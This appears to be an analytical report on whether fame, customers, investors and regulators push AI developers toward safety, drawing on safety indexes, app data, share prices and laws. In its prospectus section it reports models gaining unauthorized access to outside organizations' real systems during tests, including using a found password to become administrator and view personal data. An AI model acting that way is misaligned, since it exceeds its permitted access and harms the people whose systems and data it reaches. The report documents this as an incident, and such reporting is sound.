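Anthropic's founders built it around safety before it had any users, so its score may show little about how fame affects an ordinary company. That is a reasonable argument for leaving it out, but dropping the one case that contradicts a pattern is risky. Even if safety scores had nothing to do with use, removing one well-chosen company would leave a perfect match 14% of the time (in 17 of the 120 possible orders). And if unusual founders are a reason for exclusion, xAI should probably go too, leaving three companies, which would line up perfectly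 by chance one time in six.

Grok and Claude have about the same share of American users, yet their makers are at opposite ends of the five companies' safety ranking. The size of the user base therefore cannot explain that gap. The most likely explanation is that the two companies' leaders want different things.

### Counting people who know the name

The number of users is an imperfect measure of fame, since people can use a chatbot because it comes with another product. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), age differences among users of Meta AI and Grok are minimal, probably because both are part of widely used products. Some Meta AI users may barely have noticed which company made it.

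For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters between March 13 and 20 which companies they had heard of. They included an invented company, Moros, to catch careless answers, and only 1.8% of respondents said they had heard of it.

When name recognition replaces use and DeepSeek is added, the rank correlation with the safety scores is 0.43 for the six companies, or 0.6 without Anthropic. This is at most modest evidence that better-known companies are safer, since random shuffling would produce 0.43 or more about one time in five. Much of the correlation also depends on DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a low safety score, and it falls to 0.1 for the other five companies when DeepSeek is removed.

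The index is a poor guide to how a Chinese company responds to American opinion. The Future of Life Institute cautioned in the 2025 edition that the index grades companies on self-governance and information sharing, norms that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI.

The survey also asked about companies, not products. Many people who have seen pictures made by Grok may not know the name xAI, and if a scandal damages a brand, the product's name may matter more than the developer's. Nearly everyone knows Google from its search engine, so its 96% is a better measure of how much it has to lose than of how closely people watch its AI.

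Anthropic's 47% name recognition may be partly a result of its caution. Its dispute with the Pentagon had made headlines shortly before the survey, and Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of the company. The gap was 10 points for OpenAI and not substantial for xAI. Without an earlier survey, nobody can say how much the dispute raised Anthropic's name recognition.

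### A year of rising and falling scores

Comparing each company with its own past is a better test, because founders' aims and home countries mostly stay the same from year to year. The table shows the seven companies that appear in all three of the latest editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
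| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

The headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'*, a December 2025 Fortune article (Kulp, 2025), named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for earning some of the worst safety grades. The three companies then had nearly equal scores. By July, Meta's score had improved, while the other two had fallen sharply. These opposite changes after the same bad publicity suggest that a company's response depends on something other than the publicity.

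Both Meta and xAI received plenty of other bad publicity. Sexualized pictures made by xAI's Grok caused a worldwide scandal in January 2026. Reviewers also criticized Meta over chatbots that acted as sexual companions and over children's safety, for which they cited a jury's $375 million finding against the company. Nobody has published a count of the coverage that would allow a precise comparison, but a lack of public attention can hardly explain why xAI became less careful.

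Between December and July, Meta's grades rose in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, but its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−. So its improvement came mostly from tests, policies and disclosures, not from a better record with users.

Several things besides reputation could explain Meta's rise. The company had changed its AI leadership, and the reviewers noticed a different attitude to the risks afterward. Legal deadlines were approaching in Europe and the United States, and several developers expanded their safety frameworks. Meta also answered the questionnaire, which it had not done for the December edition. The Future of Life Institute had recommended answering it as a fairly easy way for Meta to improve its score. xAI answered in December but not in 2026.

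### Changes in the scorecard itself

The index has changed along with the companies. It had 33 indicators and six reviewers in July 2025, 35 indicators and eight reviewers in December, and 37 indicators and seven reviewers in July 2026. Only four reviewers served on all three panels. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and then fell by 0.55, although the company had no published safety framework at any point. We should be careful about reading much into xAI's fall of 0.58 or Meta's much smaller rise when the score of a company that changed so little on paper moved that much.

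One of the new indicators, covering major safety incidents and how the company responded, creates a more direct problem for this comparison. A scandal that reaches the news can now lower a company's score even if the company becomes more careful afterward.

This can explain only a small part of xAI's fall. Its grade for current harms was already an F in December, before the scandal. An F covers scores below 0.7, so a further drop in that area could have lowered the overall score, which averages six areas, by less than 0.12. xAI's overall score fell by 0.52 between December and July. Most of the decline came from other areas, including governance, which fell from a D to an F, and information sharing, which fell from a C to a D. The scandal might still have made reviewers harsher in those areas, but they had other reasons, such as finding no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

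Popular products are also at a disadvantage in incident records because they have more users. If two chatbots each seriously harm one user in a million, one with 800 million users would harm 800 people, and one with 8 million would harm eight. Reporters and lawyers are much more likely to find victims of the first, even though both are equally safe for each user. The index may therefore underrate the care that large companies take with visible harms, while giving them credit for policies that a large legal department can easily write.

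### What reputational pressure seems to buy

The index's whistleblowing indicators give the clearest sign that publicity can change what companies do. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after news reports about its restrictions on former employees. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI's rivals to do the same. By the December edition, Anthropic had promised to publish its own policy, and by the next edition it had done so. New laws may also have encouraged Anthropic, but the sequence is what one would expect if the comparison with OpenAI embarrassed the company.

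Publishing a policy takes little effort, though, and does not always change how a company treats its staff. In 2026, reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing the company.

Expensive tests, by contrast, have become less common. A human uplift trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without help from an AI model, so it is one of the more direct ways to study a severe hazard. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index credited only Anthropic with running such trials for biological risks. A year later, the institute found that no company had run one on the flagship model that the index assessed. The ambiguous results of Anthropic's long laboratory trial may help explain why, but including these trials as one item in the index was evidently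 not enough to make companies pay for a slow and difficult test.

### Checking against a transparency ranking

A second scorecard can show whether these results depend on one institute's judgment. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclosed, from the sources of their training data to their methods for enforcing rules on misuse. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The yes-or-no questions left less room than a reviewer's letter grade does for a company's reputation to influence the result.

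Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and xAI 14. For the five companies with figures on use, the order is the same as in the safety index, except that Google ranks above OpenAI here. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to lead the safety index only because the reviewers think well of it.

| Measures compared | Correlation for all companies | Without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
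| Use and safety score (five companies) | 0 | 1 |
| Use and transparency score (five companies) | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Name recognition and safety score (six companies) | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| Name recognition and transparency score (six companies) | 0.43 | 0.7 |

Both indexes reward disclosure and cover nearly the same companies, so they are not independent tests. Anthropic is the exception in each, and there are too few developers to settle the question.

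Wan and colleagues suggest a more limited role for reputation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, ranked in the middle. Perhaps major companies want to avoid the embarrassment of ranking at the bottom but see little benefit in reaching the top. If so, fame would only prevent the worst behavior, an effect that a rank correlation would tend to miss.

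The trend since 2023 is a problem for the idea that fame guarantees a minimum level of transparency. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 in a single year. The Reuters Institute estimates that the core user base of every major chatbot roughly doubled over about the same period, so growing popularity did not stop companies from becoming more secretive.

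Some of the decline is due to a harder test. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same in 2025, and 55 were new. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. But some companies did disclose less than before, regardless of changes to the test. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, and Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

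Companies that took part in the scorecard's 2024 edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items. Like the whistleblowing policies, this suggests that comparison with rivals can prompt disclosures, at least for a time.

### Richer companies and business customers

Wealth does not explain the rankings well. Google and Meta have far more money than Anthropic but score lower on both indexes. Money may still matter among companies with similar aims. Capability may matter too, since the three leaders in the safety index have some of the most capable models.

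Companies differ much more clearly by type of customer, at least on transparency. IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) scored highest, and all three sell AI mainly to businesses. The four business-focused companies averaged 68, those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30, and the two consumer-focused companies averaged 23.

Wan and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data, test results and available safeguards. Most people choosing a chatbot have little use for a list of data sources. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' game, developers benefit from being safe when enough customers act on reliable information, and business buyers probably do so more often than people looking for help with an email. A developer that sells to businesses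 could therefore have a strong reason to be open even if it isn't famous.

However, the sample was partly self-selected. All four business-focused developers had agreed to prepare their own reports, which tends to raise a score. Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined, and one company refused because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business-focused developer. Amazon, the best known of the four, scored only 39. Business customers may ask harder questions than consumers do, but companies can answer them privately, which would not raise an index score.

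## Whether customers and investors reward caution

Attention can make a developer careful only if someone punishes carelessness or rewards care. Business buyers, ordinary users and investors could all do this. In early 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made it unusually easy for ordinary users.

### A weekend of switching

On Friday, February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over its limits on military use of Claude. OpenAI announced the same day that it would supply ChatGPT for the Pentagon's classified work. ChatGPT users who disliked this could switch to another free app.

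Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often on Saturday as on Friday, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that tracks app use. Republic World (2026) reported that downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. Claude's downloads therefore doubled in two days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% on Saturday, and that Claude was the most popular app on US phones by Monday.

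These percentages sound large partly because few people uninstall an app on an ordinary day. From February 28 to March 3, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, so the backlash caused about as many extra uninstalls in four days as ChatGPT would normally see in eight. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 250.5 million people a day worldwide despite the backlash. Permanently losing two million of them would have reduced that audience by less than 1%.

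The downloads are also an uncertain measure of approval. President Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and some people probably tried Claude because it was in the news. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported at the time that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

### What remained by July

The polling company YouGov asks US adults who have used generative AI in the past 30 days which tools they would consider using, and then which one they like most. YouGov (2026) compared the answers from February with those from July. Only the last two days of February came after the break with the Pentagon, so this is almost a before-and-after comparison.

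| Tool | Share who preferred it, February to July | Change from February to July |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.7% | −5.9 points |
| Gemini | 18.2% | +6.8 points |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 8.2% | +3.0 points |
| Claude | 6.1% | +0.8 points |

Claude's gain was less than an eighth of Gemini's, though still respectable for a tool with so few admirers. YouGov published no margin of error, so some of the gain may be noise. Even if every new admirer of Claude had come from ChatGPT, which lost a lot of support, they would account for only about a seventh of ChatGPT's decline.

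If people left ChatGPT for Gemini or Copilot in protest, they didn't keep up the protest for long. On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Gemini and Copilot, which gained the most by July, therefore belonged to companies that had made the same kind of deal as OpenAI.

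YouGov notes that Gemini's rise came while Google was promoting new models and AI agents around its annual developer conference. YouGov did not test whether the promotion caused the rise, and Google can also show Gemini to people who already use its other products. But new abilities and publicity seem to explain the large movements of 2026 better than any company's restraint does.

Claude was much less popular than ChatGPT even among people who knew of it, so its lower name recognition does not fully explain the gap in support. YouGov found that 59.3% of respondents knew of Claude and 94.3% knew of ChatGPT. Dividing each tool's support by the share who knew of it gives about 10% for Claude and 36% for ChatGPT.

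Earlier scandals also did little visible damage to ChatGPT. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who reported using it still rose in the year to February 2026, which included the sycophantic update and the criticism of its replies to people in distress. Use might have grown faster without them, but users were clearly not leaving in large numbers. In the media game, even a fairly cheap safety measure benefited the developer only if at least 31% of users acted on reliable reports, and these figures give no evidence that so many do.

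### What people say and what they buy

Customers switch less than their survey answers would suggest. Most adults in Pew's 2026 survey were uneasy about AI and its makers, but Pew did not ask them to give anything up. Someone can want safer AI but be unwilling to pay $5 more a month or use a worse chatbot to get it.

A choice experiment is a better way to measure this. Researchers show people pairs of products that differ in price, ability and safety, and ask which they would buy. Suppose two chatbots are identical except that outside experts have tested one for dangerous abilities. If the tested one costs $23 a month, the other costs $20, and people split evenly between them, then the typical participant values the tests at about $3 a month. The choices are still hypothetical, and people tend to say they would pay more than they actually would.

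Even a well-designed experiment could understate how much people care about severe hazards. Canceling one subscription barely reduces these hazards, so someone could reasonably keep using ChatGPT while wanting the government to make every developer more careful. The gap between what people say and what they buy therefore doesn't prove they are insincere, but it does mean developers can't expect customers to pay for this kind of safety.

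A reputation for safety might still help a company by making its product seem more reliable, but there is little sign of this among AI users in general. YouGov took the share of people who thought a tool was accurate and subtracted the share who thought it was inaccurate. Claude scored 24.3 points among people who knew of it, while ChatGPT scored about 32 after the same adjustment for awareness. People may trust the tool they use most, or they may not know that Claude's maker emphasizes safety.

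### Alphabet loses $100 billion

Investors can react much faster than users. On February 8, 2023, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by nearly 8% just after reporters noticed a mistake in an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard. The fall reduced Alphabet's market value by about $100 billion. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier.

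The telescope error that many headlines blamed could hardly have destroyed $100 billion of future profits by itself. Microsoft had demonstrated its Bing chatbot the day before, and Google presented its own AI plans at an event in Paris on the day its shares fell. Investors may have concluded that Google was careless, or that it was falling behind.

Microsoft's experience favors the second explanation. Its demonstration also contained errors, including misstated figures from a clothing company's financial report, and they came to light within a week. Microsoft's shares suffered no comparable fall. If investors had mainly been punishing inaccuracy, they would have had reason to punish both companies. However, Google had more to lose from an unreliable chatbot than Microsoft did because of its famous search engine.

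The two explanations also overlap. A mistake in an advertisement that Google could easily have checked suggested that its chatbot was not ready, which made it more believable that the company was falling behind. Managers could try to avoid another such day either by checking more carefully or by catching up faster. Google released Bard the next month.

One day's trading can't show how investors usually respond to AI failures. The event studies of car recalls pooled dozens or hundreds of announcements, and the later studies found little lasting harm to share prices. AI developers are harder to study this way because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during their scandals of 2024 and 2025. Google, Microsoft and Meta had traded shares, but each company is so large that a chatbot's failure may barely affect its share price unless investors think the failure threatens the rest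 of the business.

### A delay and a rising share price

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behavior match human values and intentions). Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

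*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped after the delay. They closed more than 15% higher that day, according to *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. If shareholders cared only about winning the race, a delay of this kind should have worried them.

A 15% rise adds more than $150 billion to the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion. A six-week delay is unlikely to be worth that much, and so is a mistake about a telescope. The Chinese article mentions another possible cause, which is that investors expected Anthropic to announce a discovery that challenged ML-KEM, a widely used encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. Such a discovery would have been impressive evidence of what Anthropic's technology could do.

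Amodei made his announcement in the same November essay that proposed new laws for frontier developers, and some investors may have expected such laws to hold back Anthropic's rivals. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, and a newly listed company's share price can move a lot without much news.

The rise therefore does not prove that investors reward caution, but it suggests that a company with strong products already on sale can announce a short delay in advance without frightening them. This is useful for managers to know, because they might otherwise decide against a delay for fear of how investors would react.

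A report from before the share sale suggests the opposite. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites three sources who said that in September Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had just called for an industrywide slowdown. The sources were anonymous and described only a plan, so this is weak evidence that the approaching sale made Anthropic hurry. But it suggests that Anthropic did not expect a reputation for caution to be enough when a rival had an impressive new product.

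### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe in its prospectus how safety could affect its profits. The risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of the one Meta wrote before its own share sale, according to figures published with Mills' article. That length does not by itself show candor, since lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that companies routinely warn investors about changes in government policy.

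In some of the more specific warnings, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Investors could read these disclosures before the sale and still bought $81 billion of shares.

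According to passages quoted by Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Anthropic warned that any safety controversy could badly damage its business, "whether actual or perceived, and regardless of fault or frequency". This looks like strong support for the scrutiny effect, but the last part weakens it. A precaution is worth only as much as it reduces the expected loss:

(chance of an incident without the precaution − chance with it) × cost of an incident.

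If an incident would cost $10 billion and a precaution lowers its probability from 5% to 3%, the precaution is worth $200 million to the company. If a false accusation would cost just as much, and careful and careless companies are equally likely to face one, that added risk gives the company a reason to spend more on public relations but no additional reason to be careful.

Openness can put a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny, and might impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". It also warned that the rules it supports could slow its growth. If Anthropic is right, a developer that reports its own failures may suffer for it while a secretive rival does not. The company had an interest in presenting its openness as a sacrifice, but the problem is real whenever outsiders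 learn about a danger only from the company that discloses it.

Nolan also highlighted a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so once a disaster wipes out that value, a larger one costs shareholders nothing extra. They therefore have too little reason to pay to prevent the worst outcomes, even if they are well informed.

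Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible, so its prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic's managers believed a great mission would attract investors but expensive caution might put them off.

### How much power shareholders have

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less, but Fudan University's analysis called Anthropic's commitment to safety the main thing that sets its brand apart and an important source of extra value. Both could be true of different investors. The record sale shows that the legal duty did not deter most investors, but nobody knows what the shares would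 have sold for without it.

Outside shareholders also have little direct control over how careful Anthropic is. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally chooses a majority of the directors. Outside shareholders who wanted faster releases could not simply vote out the board.

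Investors could still sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to attract staff who are partly paid in shares. Mills noted that pressure from public investors to build better models than competitors could increasingly conflict with Anthropic's safety commitments. The founders have enough votes to resist that pressure, but also to ignore investors who want more caution.

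### Do business customers pay for safety?

Business customers have more reason than most users to ask how a model behaves. A company that lets an AI agent work in its systems could lose data or money if the agent goes wrong. Rolfes told Morningstar that the possible damage from a failure grows as agents gain autonomy and access to real systems. This greater risk should help a developer with a good safety record.

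Anthropic is a good test case because it has a small public following but large sales to businesses. In YouGov's data, Claude was the favorite of 7.1% of knowledge workers and 1.9% of frontline and operational workers, which is consistent with people discovering it through office work.

But high sales to businesses do not show that those businesses were paying for safety. Claude may have been better at coding, or better value. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards. He blamed several unpopular models, an impressive competitor in Astra and concerns about how Anthropic retained data from its Fable model. He did not mention customers leaving because a rival was safer.

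The concern about data suggests that many business customers take safety to mean that a supplier protects their information and keeps its agents under control. They can put such demands into a contract. They have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers from a biological attack. Some precautions serve both purposes, since an agent that stays within its instructions is safer for everyone, but business customers will mostly reward precautions that help them.

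The Pentagon dispute shows how expensive it can be to disagree with a large customer. Anthropic said in its legal challenge that the government's restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That estimate may be high, because the company was trying to persuade a court that it had suffered serious harm. But even a fraction of that would far exceed what Anthropic could have expected to earn from a weekend of free downloads.

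Caution can also bring in customers. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, it gave about 40 organizations access, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Apple. By June 2026 it had expanded access to about 150, among them NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Restricting the model put Anthropic in close contact with institutions that any technology company would want as customers. This worked because the model was extremely useful as well as dangerous, so a company that withheld a mediocre model would get no such benefit.

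For a developer with little name recognition, business customers can therefore matter more than public opinion. A few large buyers with the expertise to test a model can demand changes that millions of casual users wouldn't notice. But a buyer that is important enough can also demand that the developer remove a safeguard, as the Pentagon did.

### A binding promise or a veneer

Advertising caution could make it harder for a company to behave carelessly. Rolfes described safety as central to Anthropic's brand, and a company with such a brand has more to lose from a safety scandal than one that never claimed to be careful. Customers, staff and critics can compare its actions with its advertising.

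Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, takes a much harsher view. She argues that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and dropped it when it stopped serving the company's interests. She also thinks the company, from its first safety policy onward, paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have already misused Claude for fraud and attempts to create malware. In her view, then, Anthropic's reputation was never a good guide to how well it protected people.

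Altman has called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", comparing it to exaggerating a danger and then selling the solution. He runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he has an interest in saying this, but the timing of Anthropic's announcements gives the charge some support. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale on June 1, 2026, published its report on a possible pause in AI development on June 4, and released Fable 5 on June 9. The release did not contradict the report, which asked for a pause only if other leading developers joined in, but Anthropic got attention for its concern at a valuable time while giving up little.

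A company that is cautious only for show can be expected to drop its caution when it becomes expensive. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. It kept its two limits on military use when the Pentagon threatened its business, and it delayed a training run less than two weeks after going public. But it also rewrote its pause pledge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost, while calling other decisions deeply disappointing and its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

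Anthropic may have kept its refusal to help with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons partly because anyone could understand it, and the company had repeated it so often that giving in would have been humiliating. The pause pledge depended on technical thresholds and contained exceptions that even many of its admirers had overlooked, so most customers would not have noticed when Anthropic changed it. Advertising safety may therefore hold a company most firmly to promises simple enough for its customers to remember, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for severe hazards.

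Far fewer people follow the technical promises closely, but they can still embarrass the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Anthropic announced its training delay two days after the article appeared, amid mounting criticism from these former allies. It had originally planned to begin the training in November, so it had probably decided on the delay before the article came out. The longer-running criticism could still have influenced the decision, and these critics, unlike most users, would have known what to ask for.

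## Whether attention brings regulation or political support for speed

Critics and customers can embarrass a developer, but a government can fine it, block its product or stop buying from it. A government can also help developers move faster, for example by overriding stricter local laws. Since 2022, public attention to AI has contributed to both kinds of action.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

ChatGPT's first serious legal trouble followed a data breach on March 20, 2023, that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI had no legal base in the European Union at the time, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), so no single country's regulator was responsible for it. Italy's data protection authority acted ten days after the breach, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there.

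The block lasted about four weeks. In a notice of April 28, 2023, the Italian authority listed what OpenAI had changed. The company explained which personal data it used to train its models and gave people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to that use. People could ask OpenAI to delete false information about them. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. These precautions were fairly cheap and unrelated to severe hazards, but OpenAI took them because of a legal order, and some also helped people outside Italy.

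The fine that followed had less effect. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that in November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for, among other things, training ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) notes that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, without examining the alleged violations. OpenAI had set up a European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, and EU privacy law generally gives the lead to the regulator where a company has its headquarters.

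According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only fine of its kind in Europe, so none is now in force. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month when it faced losing a national market, while the fine took 20 months to impose and lasted 16.

### Chatbots and teenagers

US officials moved fastest when reporters described harm to children. On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation the next day, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies 11 days after the report. Meta had removed the passages before the report was published, after Reuters asked about them.

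On September 11, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to young people. The companies were Alphabet, Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the maker of Character.AI. Only 3% of US adults use Character.AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. Character.AI was not widely known, so its maker was on the list because of who used the chatbots and what had allegedly happened to them.

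California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots a month later, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it is human. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

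The law applies to companies of any size that offer such a chatbot. By the time it took effect, OpenAI had introduced parental controls and Character.AI had ended open-ended chats for users under 18, a step the law did not require. Both companies faced lawsuits from families, so they had a reason to act before the legal deadline.

### Rules that start at 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more caution from the most popular online services. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

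OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT was well above the threshold. In February 2026, the Commission said in a written answer that it aimed to decide on ChatGPT's status by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). It designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, five months after that target. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, called this a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT will therefore have been over the threshold for at least 15 months before the extra duties apply.

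The designation covers less of ChatGPT than its fame might suggest. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold. But according to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the decision covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information, not its conversational replies. Classifying ChatGPT as a platform could have given OpenAI some protection from liability, because platforms are not automatically responsible for what their users post. If the Commission reads its decision narrowly, a harmful reply that draws on no search results might fall outside the new duties.

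Other laws use computing power or revenue instead of popularity:

| Law | What triggers it | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Illegal content and harm to users, rights or elections |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general models | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | Large-scale and severe hazards |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Catastrophic risks |
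| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | Offering a companion chatbot | Suicide, deception and harm to minors |

A company that trained an enormous model and sold it only to 200 banks would have almost no public profile. The AI Act would still require it to test for severe hazards and report serious incidents, but the Digital Services Act would not apply to it. Claude is one of the most capable models in the world, but if Europeans used it at the same rate as Americans in Pew's survey (6% of adults), it would have roughly 22 million adult users in the EU, half the Digital Services Act's threshold.

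The AI Act also lets the Commission consider a model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, when deciding whether the strictest duties apply. But for severe hazards, computing power is the better trigger, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

### DeepSeek becomes famous

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" for American industry. Altman welcomed the competition in a post on X and promised to "pull up some releases". His promise is unusually direct evidence of the competition effect.

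DeepSeek's popularity seems to have mattered separately from how capable its models were. In December the company had published V3, the model on which it built R1, and specialists were already impressed. Politicians and most investors reacted only when ordinary Americans started downloading the app.

The episode quickly became an argument against regulation. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek showed the US lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and asked for federal protection from state AI laws. A month earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

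But the US government had begun to favor speed before DeepSeek's app reached the top of the app store. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on January 20 and ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development on January 23. DeepSeek gave this existing policy a more persuasive justification. It also strengthened the case for a different policy, since Amodei argued that the US should tighten its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

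Fame also brought DeepSeek scrutiny. Italy's data protection authority, which had previously acted against ChatGPT, ordered a block on DeepSeek on January 30, three days after the app's rise made headlines. Australia banned it from government devices the following week. Both governments were worried about personal data and security, and neither action required DeepSeek to test its models for severe hazards.

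### State laws and election money

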